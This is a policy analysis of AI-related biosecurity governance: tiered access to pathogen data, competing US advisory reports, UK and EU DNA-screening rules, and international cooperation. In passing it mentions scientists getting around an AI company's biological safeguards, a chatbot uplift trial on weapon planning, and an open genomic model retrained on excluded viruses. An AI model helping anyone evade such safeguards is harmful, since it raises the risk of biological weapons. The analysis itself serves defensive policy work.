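| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access with a record of use |
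| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread to new hosts, persist or escape detection | Confirmed identity |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a *trusted research environment*, a secure computer system where they can run code on the data but not copy it. Staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England. A scientist could train a model inside one, but could not take out the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data.

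Bloomfield and colleagues expect the vast majority of biological data to stay at BDL-0, because open data speeds up research and lets other scientists check it. They would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, when quick sharing can save lives.

The proposed rules would apply only to newly created data, which makes the plan practical but limits what it can achieve. BDL-1, for instance, would cover new genetic sequences from a tomato virus, even though years of similar sequences are freely available. Restricting the new sequences would inconvenience many researchers and take little away from an attacker. The case for controls is much stronger for BDL-3 and BDL-4, where the data link a virus's genes to what it does. Pannu and colleagues describe a shortage of such data as one of the main limits on current models.

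The five-level scheme has less support than some reports suggest. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that more than 100 researchers had "endorsed a framework" for biological data. They did so at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where geneticists agreed on early safety rules for genetic engineering. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the researchers endorsed the principle of controlling data to prevent harmful uses of AI. The five levels were published a year later.

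### The dispute over open data

Scientists who favour open data can question whether withholding it works, and the evidence is mixed. The developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, trained one version with data on potentially concerning viruses and one without. The version without it was worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but did about as well on other proteins. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, also left out many viruses, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. But when the developers of OpenFold, which predicts protein shapes, removed whole classes of shape from its training data, the model still predicted those classes almost as well.

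Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise their levels if models can learn dangerous abilities from harmless data. They propose experiments that add or remove particular datasets and measure what changes. Governments should wait for some of those results before restricting the lower levels, where restrictions would affect the most research. Waiting is riskier at BDL-4, because a dataset published in the meantime can't be withdrawn.

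The developers of an earlier genomic model left viruses that infect complex organisms out of its training data, but they released the model openly, and within weeks other scientists had trained it further on such viruses. Pannu and colleagues concluded in their preprint that the precaution had done little to reduce real-world risk. The Center therefore argues that control has to begin with the data rather than with each developer's choices.

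Another objection is that restricted data makes research harder to reproduce. If a laboratory trains a model inside a secure system, other laboratories need permission before they can check the work. In her testimony, Pannu replied that scientists already accept limits on health and genetic records to protect privacy, and that research on those records continues. Some of the secure systems keep a public log of every analysis, which may make checking easier for people who have access.

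The privacy comparison shows that controlled access can be workable, but it is less convincing evidence that control would prevent misuse. A leaked health database harms the people in it but leaves other databases protected, whereas one leaked copy of a dangerous virus dataset could defeat the purpose of guarding it. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that the successful examples from health research don't involve training large AI models, which needs far more computing power.

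Researchers also have reason to worry about who would decide. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the committees controlling access to genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide, and that scientists have found some of their decisions arbitrary. Appeals are difficult or impossible. To avoid these problems, they propose an independent Pathogen Data Board that would write clear rules, with guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting data, and a local or regional committee would check the classification. Congress would pay for a secure system that small laboratories could use.

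These protections address the complaint about arbitrary decisions better than the one about concentrated power, because the Board would still decide what counts as dangerous for both universities and companies. Bloomfield and colleagues defend this by arguing that research funders and local committees are too close to the scientists they oversee. They also concede that the plan can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Until then, American scientists could face restrictions on data that laboratories in other countries publish freely.

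Under the plan, developers of biological models who used the most hazardous data could not openly release their code and weights. Academic careers reward such releases, and the Center's preliminary analysis found that most biological models already have open weights. But Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if the riskiest data were secure, developers could release other models with less worry about what others might train them to do. Official guidance would also spare developers from guessing which viruses to leave out of their training data.

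Some experts doubt that the danger justifies new rules. In Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University stressed that making biological weapons is "very complex, very complicated" even with information from AI. Anita Cicero, the Center's deputy director, answered that people should listen to developers about what the next generation of models may do. Pannu later told Axios that forecasters have repeatedly failed to predict AI's progress, so it is worth preparing for the worst cases even without knowing when they might happen. That argument could justify almost any restriction, so it is persuasive only if the restrictions are as narrow as the Center promises.

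Officials who mainly want faster research may accept controls on data more readily. In *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology asks Congress to create a single point of entry to high-quality biological data and to fund standards that make it ready for AI. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, likewise presents managed access as part of fixing a system in which American data is scattered and hard to combine. A government already building a shared system can add identity checks at much lower cost than one imposing them on hundreds of separate databases.

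Data rules would still do nothing about a capable tool trained on older, public data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the Center's approach with one that NTI published in January 2026, which would control access to tools according to their risk. The two approaches would work best together, since a developer could restrict a new tool even when all its training data is already public.

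## Assessing the evidence for US policymakers: academies, commissions and think tanks

The Johns Hopkins center favors specific rules, but a congressional office also needs to know how strong the case for any rule is. American officials get such assessments from scientific academies, commissions and think tanks. These bodies read many of the same studies, so their reports differ largely because of who requested, wrote and reviewed them.

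### How each kind of body works

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private, nonprofit institutions that advise the government under an 1863 charter. For each study, a committee answers a sponsor's written question. The 2023 executive order on AI directed the Defense Department to commission the study that became *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, and the department helped set its scope. The National Academies appointed 12 experts to the committee from universities, government laboratories and companies such as Microsoft. Nine outside reviewers commented on the draft in confidence, and two more people made sure the committee considered the comments. The reviewers did not have to endorse the conclusions and never saw the final draft.

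This process makes it hard for one enthusiast or company to steer a report, but it is slow and applies only to *consensus reports*. The Academies also publish workshop summaries, which record what participants said without endorsing it. For example, the National Academy of Medicine's *Preparing for a Future of AI-Enabled Biology* describes a two-day workshop in August 2026 on how biological risks from AI may change over the next decade. The organizers plan to publish a short summary of the workshop's main themes, but these will not be findings of the National Academies.

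A commission has political standing. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) within the legislative branch, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). Four of its 11 commissioners are sitting members of Congress, two from each party, so they can introduce its recommendations as bills. The NSCEB consulted more than 1,800 people, adopted its April 2025 report unanimously and gave officials with clearance a classified annex.

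The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is a privately funded group of former senior policymakers. It is now part of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and its influence depends on its members' reputations and contacts.

Think tanks choose their own subjects, can publish quickly and don't need a committee's agreement, so they can argue for a point of view. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), for instance, centered a paper on the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. But readers have to do more of the checking that the Academies' reviewers would have done.

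### What the National Academies concluded in 2025

The National Academies committee considered three harmful uses of biological AI tools, from the simplest to the most complex. It found that existing tools could design toxins, but the harm would probably stay local. The tools might predict a few traits linked to how severe a disease is, but a shortage of data and the complexity of biology limited their use for making a known pathogen more harmful. No available tool could design a new virus, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. Someone would also have to make and test any design, and AI does not necessarily make that easier.

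The committee proposed an "if-then" strategy instead of predicting when this would change. Agencies would treat new data as an early warning of new AI abilities. For example, if researchers found clear links between viruses' genes and the severity of disease, the government would test whether AI models could predict or design severity. If a model could reliably generate a new virus able to copy itself, the government would assess the risk of weapons.

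With this strategy, nobody has to guess a date. But it requires thresholds, which the committee left to the agencies, and enough time to act after a warning. Other scientists needed only weeks to add viruses back to one genomic model, so an agency that waited until a dangerous dataset was public could be too late. It would need to start when someone proposes to collect the data.

This is more urgent because the committee also recommended that federal research agencies create and publish AI-ready biological datasets, which would help medicine but could also lead to the worrying abilities sooner. The committee suggested weighing risks against benefits, but did not say which data, if any, should stay restricted.

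The National Academies excluded general chatbots from the report, used no classified information and said the report was "not intended to be a threat assessment". Their press release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), summarised the findings accurately but didn't mention that chatbots were excluded. Someone who read only the release could easily think the findings apply to AI in general.

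### The National Academies and CSIS compared

CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warned that chatbots were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices develop biological weapons. CSIS and the Academies were mostly answering different questions, so this warning contradicts the Academies less directly than it seems to.

| Question | National Academies | CSIS | Later evidence |
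|---|---|---|---|
| Can chatbots help novices? | Outside the study | Almost | Large gains on computer tasks, unclear gains in the laboratory |
| Can biological AI tools design a new virus? | No | Not yet, but policy can't wait | Working viruses that infect bacteria, but no published human pathogen |
| Can AI-designed toxins get past DNA screening? | Possibly | Yes, with existing software | Repaired software catches most redesigned proteins |
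| When should the government act? | When data or abilities cross a threshold | Before dangerous abilities arrive | – |

CSIS cited and accepted the Academies' account of the facts on biological tools, but disagreed about how reassuring it was. An unnamed biosecurity expert told CSIS that the tools would probably improve substantially within three to five years. CSIS also cited Epoch AI figures showing that the computing power used to train leading biological tools grew nearly 21-fold a year from 2017 to 2021. Growth has since slowed to two- or threefold a year, which is still fast.

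CSIS took the phrase "on the cusp" from OpenAI, which had used it in February 2025 about its own models. CSIS attributed it to "recent assessments", which makes the support sound broader than one company's judgement. CSIS also had other evidence, including the virology test and a trial in which one Anthropic employee using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91% on planning a weapon. Anthropic had set 80% as the level at which a model would substantially increase the risk. But CSIS acknowledged that the participants' average was below 80%, and the best score in a group is weak evidence of what a typical user could do.

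CSIS was more persuasive about how quickly reassuring evidence becomes outdated. In December 2024, a group of university and industry experts had concluded that the public literature did not show a significant increase in risk from chatbots. They relied partly on tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had published earlier that year. By April 2025, OpenAI expected its models to cross its threshold for high risk soon. The experts had described the evidence correctly, but it was about models that were already being replaced.

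Later results support CSIS more on computer-based work than on laboratory work, even though the novices in the Active Site trial used newer models than the one OpenAI had described in February 2025. There is even less evidence about real attackers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes an Anthropic report on working scientists who had got around the company's biological safeguards. Anthropic did not claim that they meant any harm.

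The Academies' finding on viruses now needs qualifying because AI has generated viruses that infect bacteria. Its more important point was that nobody had shown a tool designing a pandemic pathogen, and that still holds in the published literature. A committee member wrote in The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian". That fairly summarizes what the committee studied, but it can't settle the argument about chatbots.

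The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a useful comparison because it was not written for a single government. It supports CSIS's view of tacit knowledge, but its uncertainty about real-world risk is closer to the Academies' caution. These conclusions are compatible, but together they do not settle whether to act.

The Academies and CSIS differ on whether policy should wait for proof of a danger. CSIS argued that security policy can't be limited to dangers that have already appeared, citing Pearl Harbor and the September 11 attacks as cases where attackers did something new. That argument doesn't limit which dangers policy should cover, since anyone can imagine an unprecedented attack. The Academies' approach risks acting too late, because the proof it requires could be a disaster or a dataset that nobody can withdraw.

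It would make more sense to require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Testing a biological tool costs little and harms nobody if the tool turns out to be safe, so the government should not need much evidence to start. Restricting a whole class of research data can delay medicines, so it should need much more. By this standard, the two bodies agree more than they seem to. Both wanted the government's AI testing institute to evaluate biological tools, and both wanted better methods for screening DNA orders.

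### Two commissions with different jobs

The NSCEB wrote mainly about competition with China and treated biological safety as part of staying ahead. It argued that the United States relies too heavily on two "blunt and reactive" tools: moratoriums, which stop research altogether, and lists of dangerous organisms, which work poorly for risks that nobody understands yet. The government took 13 years to update its guidance on DNA screening and ten years to modernise its oversight of the riskiest research.

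The NSCEB proposed replacing scattered oversight by many agencies with a single body, probably in the Commerce Department. It would look for emerging risks, pay for better safety tools, enforce DNA screening and license high-containment laboratories. It would also run a system through which scientists could report problems without blame. A single body would be easier to hold responsible, but the commission chose Commerce partly because of its culture of promoting innovation, and a department that promotes an industry may be slow to restrain it. Separate leadership and a public record of enforcement would reduce that risk.

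In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of DNA orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Evans, Lim and Jeffery wrote in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (2026) that the NSCEB's call for reform partly inspired the bill.

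The NSCEB deliberately left the full range of biological threats to the Bipartisan Commission, whose July 2026 update focuses more on defence. The Bipartisan Commission wants investment in AI that spots unusual disease patterns, speeds up treatments and helps investigators tell whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. It also wants biological design tools to mark their output so that investigators can trace it. These are useful additions to a debate that mostly concerns prevention.

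The commission's account of the evidence is less careful. It stated that controlled trials had shown that people with modest scientific training wrote significantly better plans for acquiring weapons when they used AI, but it cited no source. The description resembles Anthropic's small 2025 trial. The update doesn't mention the null results from RAND and Active Site. It calls for repeatable uplift trials, but the endnote cites SecureBio's virology test, which is a benchmark rather than an uplift trial.

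The commission also wrote that each protein in Microsoft's screening study had "retained its function" after AI redesigned it, which the study did not test. None of these errors makes the recommendations wrong, since better outbreak detection would be worthwhile even without AI. But officials should not use the update as a guide to how much AI helps an attacker.

### What the other think tanks add

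CSIS contributed most on biological tools and DNA screening. It cited an Epoch AI survey that found safeguards in fewer than 3% of 370 biological models. It also noted that the main American list of controlled pathogens and toxins has only 63 entries, or about 150 with export-controlled items included, so a dangerous design that resembles none of them could pass screening. CSIS therefore wanted the White House science office to plan a standard screening system that uses AI to assess what a sequence does.

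*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, goes further towards regulation, proposing that the government set safety goals for frontier models and license private auditors to enforce them. Private firms could hire specialists more easily than a government agency can. But developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient auditor, so the plan would work only if the government checked the auditors and withdrew licences from careless ones.

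The Belfer Center also proposed screening every order longer than 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) and licensing sensitive laboratory equipment. Equipment buyers would need advance approval and would have to register any resale. Licensing could stop an attacker who doesn't need to order DNA, but it would burden ordinary laboratories, and its value would depend on how short the list of licensed equipment was.

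The Belfer Center expects AI to lower barriers for beginners first and to help design worse pathogens later. But it also calls the design of viruses a near-term concern, because their genomes are short and easier to make. This confuses building a virus with designing one. A short genome is easier to build, but the Academies found that the obstacle to design was a lack of data about how viruses cause disease and spread.

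Two other Washington think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and the Council on Strategic Risks, have focused on how companies and governments work together. Their arguments about voluntary information-sharing and antitrust rules don't depend on exactly how capable today's models are, so they should stay relevant longer than a report on models' test scores.

### Outdated reports, shared authors and missing names

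The Academies' report was partly out of date when it appeared in March 2025. The committee had held its last public meeting in October 2024, and in January the president revoked the executive order behind the study. In June the government renamed the US AI Safety Institute, to which the committee had directed its main recommendation. The NSCEB's report, which advised the government to build up a scientific workforce, had a similar problem. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* noted that the commission finished the report before the administration froze billions of dollars in research funding and cut staff at health agencies.

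A report stays useful longer if it covers what officials should watch for as well as what is true today, as the if-then strategy does. The National Academy of Medicine's aims for its August workshop included avoiding frameworks that "may quickly become outdated." The workshop will inform a new consensus study on vaccines, treatments and other medical responses to threats created with AI. The National Academies say the study's charge includes large language models, which the 2025 committee left out. The study will advise funders and developers of medical countermeasures, including CEPI, a vaccine funder that supported the workshop.

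Shared authors are harder to spot. Alexander Titus sat on both the Academies' committee and the NSCEB, and another NSCEB commissioner, Dawn Meyerriecks, reviewed the Academies' draft. Eric Schmidt, a third commissioner and former chief executive of Google, co-wrote a paper that CSIS quoted as a warning about AI and pathogens. CSIS also quoted the NSCEB. Jasper Götting of SecureBio helped write the virology test that both CSIS and the Bipartisan Commission cite. He also helped plan the August workshop and spoke at it. An OpenAI employee was on the National Academy of Medicine's planning committee.

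The field has few experts, so some overlap is unavoidable, and it doesn't mean that everyone involved thinks alike. Greg McKelvey of RAND, for example, reviewed the Academies' cautious report and later co-wrote the paper arguing that chatbots already increase the risk of biological weapons. But because of the overlap, the number of experiments is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of reports. If five reports warn about AI but all rely on the virology test and Microsoft's screening study, they offer only two pieces of evidence. A summary of another body's work, such as CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report*, doesn't count as separate evidence either.

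Recommendations also fail when nobody in particular has to carry them out. The Bipartisan Commission asked "the US, and the world" to develop benchmarks and uplift trials, and "governments at all levels" to invest in safety infrastructure, without giving a budget or a deadline. The Academies did better by naming agencies, but addressed one recommendation to five departments "and other agencies", so each could wait for the others. CSIS asked Congress and the administration to fund NIST and its AI testing centre when the administration had proposed cutting their budgets. Readers can check Congress's response to that request in its public votes.

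## Advising governments outside the United States

US federal screening policy covers only publicly funded science, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out. The European Union is considering a law that would apply to every DNA provider, and British ministers are deciding whether they want one too. Advisers in London and Brussels can therefore try to influence these decisions, while advisers in Asia, Africa and Latin America more often work through international meetings.

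### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the British government

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is an independent think tank in Whitehall that advises UK ministries. According to a UK Parliament transcript, it had three policy teams, including one on biosecurity, when a staff member gave evidence to a House of Lords committee.

Its work on screening DNA orders shows how an outside group can advise a government. Nelson and Rose, in *Report launch*, describe a workshop on screening problems that the team ran for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in October 2023. DSIT published its voluntary *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* the next year. The centre also has a seat on a government advisory panel for responsible innovation in engineering biology. In January 2026 it presented a cost-benefit study of screening to that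 panel and to DSIT.

This access did not lead to a law. When a member of the House of Lords asked for the government's view of the study, the minister Lord Vallance replied that DSIT was monitoring uptake of its voluntary guidance. He did not comment on the centre's figures (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis, probably the same study, that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent on screening.

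The centre has also published two peer-reviewed papers on screening, according to GCBR Organization Updates. One is the research article on using AI to verify customers. The other describes the gaps in current screening and sets out a programme for detecting AI-enabled pathogens. It is a perspective piece, so it cannot show how well the proposed remedies would work.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience was more cautious about biological AI tools. In earlier advice, it recommended that the government start with voluntary commitments from developers, because nobody understood the risks well enough to write suitable regulations. That was reasonable at the time, but it is harder to defend now, because the centre's own survey with RAND has put about thirteen tools in its most dangerous class, and the government could regulate those without regulating the other thousand.

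### Where the British rules stand

Screening by DNA providers is still voluntary in Britain. In *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from July, the government says it aims to decide within a year whether to put the screening guidance into law. It also plans to examine options for legislation on AI-enabled biological risks "as soon as parliamentary time allows". RAND Europe helped with the groundwork by surveying DNA providers about the guidance in a joint project with DSIT.

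The government that made these plans has since left office. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, disbanded DSIT, but his ministers appear to have kept the idea. According to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg story from August, one option is to amend existing laws so that providers must verify that customers are legitimate and report worrying requests. Ministers are also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions that hold large collections of genome sequences, which is close to the Johns Hopkins center's argument for controlling data. The story relies on unnamed sources, so it is better evidence of what ministers are discussing than of what they will do.

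The UK government has moved faster on spending. On October 24, 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced an independent nonprofit that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The lab will get £100 million of public money, and WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports another £65 million for related work on surveillance and medical countermeasures.

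The £300 million headline figure includes up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic in computing, model credits, access and technical support rather than cash. Credits are useful to a laboratory that plans to run large models, but it can't pay a virologist with them. Britain will also have one institute that tests these companies' models and another that depends on the same companies for up to two-thirds of its launch package. The two have separate jobs, but the government should make sure that the new laboratory can't lose its credits because a company's model did poorly in the other institute's tests.

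None of the laboratory's first tasks involves restricting AI models or screening DNA orders. Better detection is politically easier than regulation because it requires no new law and also helps against natural outbreaks, but it does nothing to stop an attacker from getting materials.

### RAND Europe's estimates and the EU Biotech Act

No EU-wide law currently requires DNA screening. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares three ways to increase screening, using a model that covers ten years.

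| Approach | Who would have to screen | Estimated net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Nobody | €193 million |
| Condition of EU research funding | Providers that sell to EU-funded researchers | €1.1 billion |
| EU-wide law | All providers | €4.6 billion |

RAND Europe estimates that a law would avoid €6 of losses for every €1 it costs. That ratio and the net benefit imply costs of roughly €0.9 billion a year and avoided losses of about €5.5 billion. The law would break even if it prevented only a sixth of those losses.

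The benefits of screening grow faster than the share of providers that screen, because an attacker can try more than one company. Suppose someone places the same order with three providers chosen at random, and any provider that screens will refuse it. The chance that all three refuse is about 13% if half of all providers screen, and about 86% if 95% do. The last providers to start screening therefore matter much more than the first, which is the best argument for a law over voluntary guidance.

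The ranking of the three approaches is more reliable than the sums. The avoided losses depend on how often rare disasters would happen and how many of them screening would stop, and nobody can measure either. RAND Europe also counted the cost of research being delayed, altered or moved abroad, which it had to estimate from interviews and simple assumptions. It assumed that checking a flagged order costs €100, while some companies report $20 per customer check.

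Sentinel Bio helped pay for the study, and two of its staff signed the June letter asking the US Congress for mandatory screening. The British study also found that the benefits exceeded the costs. This offers some support for the finding, although the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND have worked together before.

European advisers were asking for rules before the law appeared. Months before the proposal, Science|Business' *EU urged to consider DNA order screening to prevent an engineered pandemic* reported a suggestion that the EU bar companies anywhere in the world from selling DNA to European customers unless they screen orders. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, included biosecurity in its submission on the Biotech Act.

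The European Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, is mainly an industrial policy. The European Parliament's *European Biotech Act*, a summary of the proposal, puts investment, manufacturing and faster innovation ahead of preventing misuse. According to BILL's *European Biotech Act*, an entry in a legislative tracker, the proposal would require screening and reporting for "biotechnology products of concern".

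The EU's Biotech Act has two parts, a regulation and a directive. Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported that ministers agreed on the directive in June. The directive covers genetically modified microorganisms and the processing of organs, according to ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive*. Ministers had not agreed on the regulation, which contains the screening duties. *Biotech Act má zastavit odliv firem z Evropy*, an article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, described the Act in late September as still going through the European Parliament.

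Some of the resistance is to giving the European Commission more power. On October 7, a committee of Austria's upper house discussed the proposal, and all the parties broadly welcomed its aims. But OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that one member also cited a joint statement in which the Austrian states warn against handing ever more powers to the Commission. The states were objecting to the regulation in general, but screening could meet the same objection. Under RAND Europe's plan for a mandatory system, the Commission's own research centre would draw up the list of sequences of concern, and governments that want fewer powers in Brussels may not like that.

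The European Commission (2026) says a second Biotech Act will cover more industries. If the screening rules are cut from the first act, supporters may have another chance to include them in the second, but negotiations would have to start again.

### Do biological models fall outside the EU AI Act?

People in the field often claim that the EU AI Act barely covers specialised biological models. The Act's main duties for model developers apply to *general-purpose* models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. The strictest duties, including testing for serious risks and reporting incidents, apply only to those with "systemic risk". A model trained only on genomes can be very powerful and still not count as general-purpose, because it does one kind of work.

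Biological models would rarely be large enough to fall under the EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it takes more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the old American reporting threshold for biological models of 10^23. The Act also exempts models built solely for scientific research, and its list of high-risk uses includes hiring and policing but not protein design.

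The claim is right about most specialised tools. However, a chatbot that operates a biological tool is still a general-purpose model, and the EU's voluntary code of practice calls for developers of the most powerful ones to assess biological risks. It is also unclear whether models that handle both ordinary language and DNA sequences count as general-purpose. The Biotech Act wouldn't close the gap because its checks would cover physical products, so no European safeguard would apply to a design from an unregulated tool until somebody ordered the DNA.

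The European Commission appoints a scientific panel of independent experts to advise its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" about a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission can then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model. GCBR Organization Updates reported in July 2026 that the Commission had appointed Cassidy Nelson, who directs biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, to the panel.

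Her appointment gives the panel someone who knows the subject well and gives a British specialist a voice in EU regulation after Brexit. However, the panel's alerts cover only general-purpose models. She can advise on specialised biological tools, where her expertise would be rarest, but has no comparable power to start an investigation into them.

### Concordia AI, Tianjin University and Chinese developers

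Concordia AI works in China and Singapore and is best known abroad for explaining Chinese AI safety work to foreigners and foreign work to Chinese developers. It also helps NTI run the working group on how testers report their results. In 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI, including biological threats.

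Tianjin University's Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy has a background in the life sciences. Its main contribution is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, principles for scientists' codes of conduct that the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, endorsed in 2021. Because the guidelines are for scientists and predate the current worry about chatbots, they don't cover what AI developers should test.

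Tianjin University is a public institution, so its center is close to the government by design. Concordia AI is not part of a state body, but any group that works in China needs official goodwill to continue. This closeness is both useful and limiting for a foreign adviser, because an organization near the government is more likely to know what officials would accept but less likely to criticise the government in public.

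Chinese developers have published less about biological testing than the leading American companies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is an exception. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it tested had reached its early-warning level for biological and chemical risks, and it said firmer conclusions would require more detailed study. Anthropic and OpenAI gave similar uncertainty as the reason for their first strict safeguards.

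ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says that China has done a worse job of stopping its models from giving out dangerous biological information. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith complains more broadly that many laboratories outside the United States have not committed to the standards of OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither point shows how capable the models are. A model that answers every dangerous question may answer most of them badly, and only capability tests can determine whether it does.

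DNA screening is a better subject for cooperation. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA providers and wants screening on the agenda of the US–China talks on AI. Screening would place almost no burden on AI developers, and each side could check the other's compliance fairly easily. Institute for Progress' *How to secure the DNA supply chain* estimates that reducing the risk meaningfully would require roughly 80% of commercial providers to screen. If both figures are right, even perfect screening everywhere outside China would cover only 66% of providers.

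That calculation counts companies rather than orders, and some Chinese providers already screen. Still, it means a purely Western agreement probably won't be enough. The British government faces the same problem on a smaller scale, since a customer British providers refuse can order from another country. Its officials discussed screening with their EU counterparts in a technical exchange in the past year.

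### Asia, Africa and Latin America

The Asia Centre for Health Security in Singapore has a chapter on its website titled *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026). The chapter argues that synthetic DNA and RNA already fall under the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a UN Security Council resolution on weapons of mass destruction. It concludes that member states must already control synthetic DNA and should do so by screening both orders and customers.

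If that reading is right, a country doesn't have to wait for a new treaty, and a neighbour can ask why it has no screening law. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so nobody can force a government to accept the argument. Many governments also lack the basic laws that a screening rule would depend on. In 2026 Britain, Canada, Italy and the United States finished a project, part of a programme for Africa, that brought three more states into the Convention and helped 18 with legislation.

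Lack of funding is a recurring complaint. When delegates from 88 countries and territories met at the Global Health Security Conference in Kuala Lumpur in June 2026, pandemic preparedness funding was under significant strain, according to GCBR Organization Updates. A screening rule adds little in a country where hospitals can't sequence a virus or recognise an unusual outbreak, so a health ministry there may reasonably want laboratories first.

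Indian writers have started to treat the cost of safeguards as an opportunity for India. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* argues that screening software needs constant updates, which somebody must pay for, and that India could sell this upkeep cheaply to laboratories at home and across the Global South, as it has done with digital identity and payments. IBBIS may soon stop improving its free screening tool for lack of money, which suggests that the need for affordable upkeep is real.

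The proposal comes from a newspaper article, not an existing programme, and it leaves open who sets the standard. An Indian company could maintain the software while people in Geneva or Washington decided which sequences it should flag. The article also stresses disease in crops and livestock, which could ruin Indian farmers and halt exports. The laboratory trials and chatbot tests that dominate the Western debate, by contrast, focus on human viruses.

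African and Latin American organizations have played a smaller part. Nigerian experts belong to NTI's Global Forum, and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund plans meetings with Africa's national science academies. These meetings can give African scientists a say before governments write any rules. But the fund chose the subject, mirror life, which nobody can make yet, and the academies might have picked something more urgent.

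### The INHR recommendations of December 2025

The widest agreement so far came out of an unofficial dialogue, mainly about military AI, run by INHR and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). INHR is registered in the United States and has an arm in Geneva. The dialogue's participants come from 13 countries and include retired generals and diplomats. In May 2024 they set up a working group on AI and biology, which met in Thailand, in the United States and online, and later consulted experts in Geneva and Shanghai.

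The resulting paper, INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), lists 20 measures. Fourteen organizations endorsed it, including INHR, the Johns Hopkins center, IBBIS, Concordia AI, Tianjin University's center, a plant-science laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the United Services Institution of India, St Petersburg State University and CECIDE, a trade and development centre in Guinea and Switzerland. No leading AI developer endorsed it. CNAS experts helped draft it, but CNAS never endorses texts as an institution.

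The endorsers made agreement easier by limiting the text to harms that could have a global impact. It covers such harms from both chatbots and biological models.

| Subject | What the endorsers ask for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| DNA orders | Screening policies for DNA makers, their customers and makers of benchtop machines | Whether these should be laws, and which sequences to flag |
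| Model testing | Regular tests for the most serious biological abilities | Which result should have which consequence |
| Open models | A study of when limits on release might be appropriate | Whether any particular kind of model should stay closed |
| Biological Weapons Convention | A process that gives members scientific advice on AI | Inspections, and what to do about a suspected violation |
| Cooperation | An official contact point in every country | Its budget and powers |

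Some of the advice is specific enough to use. For example, testers should not make something in a laboratory to confirm a prediction that it is dangerous. If they need an experiment, they should work with companies on safe substitutes. The agreement of American, Chinese and Russian institutions on this is valuable because a country that suspects a rival of testing dangerous designs has a reason to test them too.

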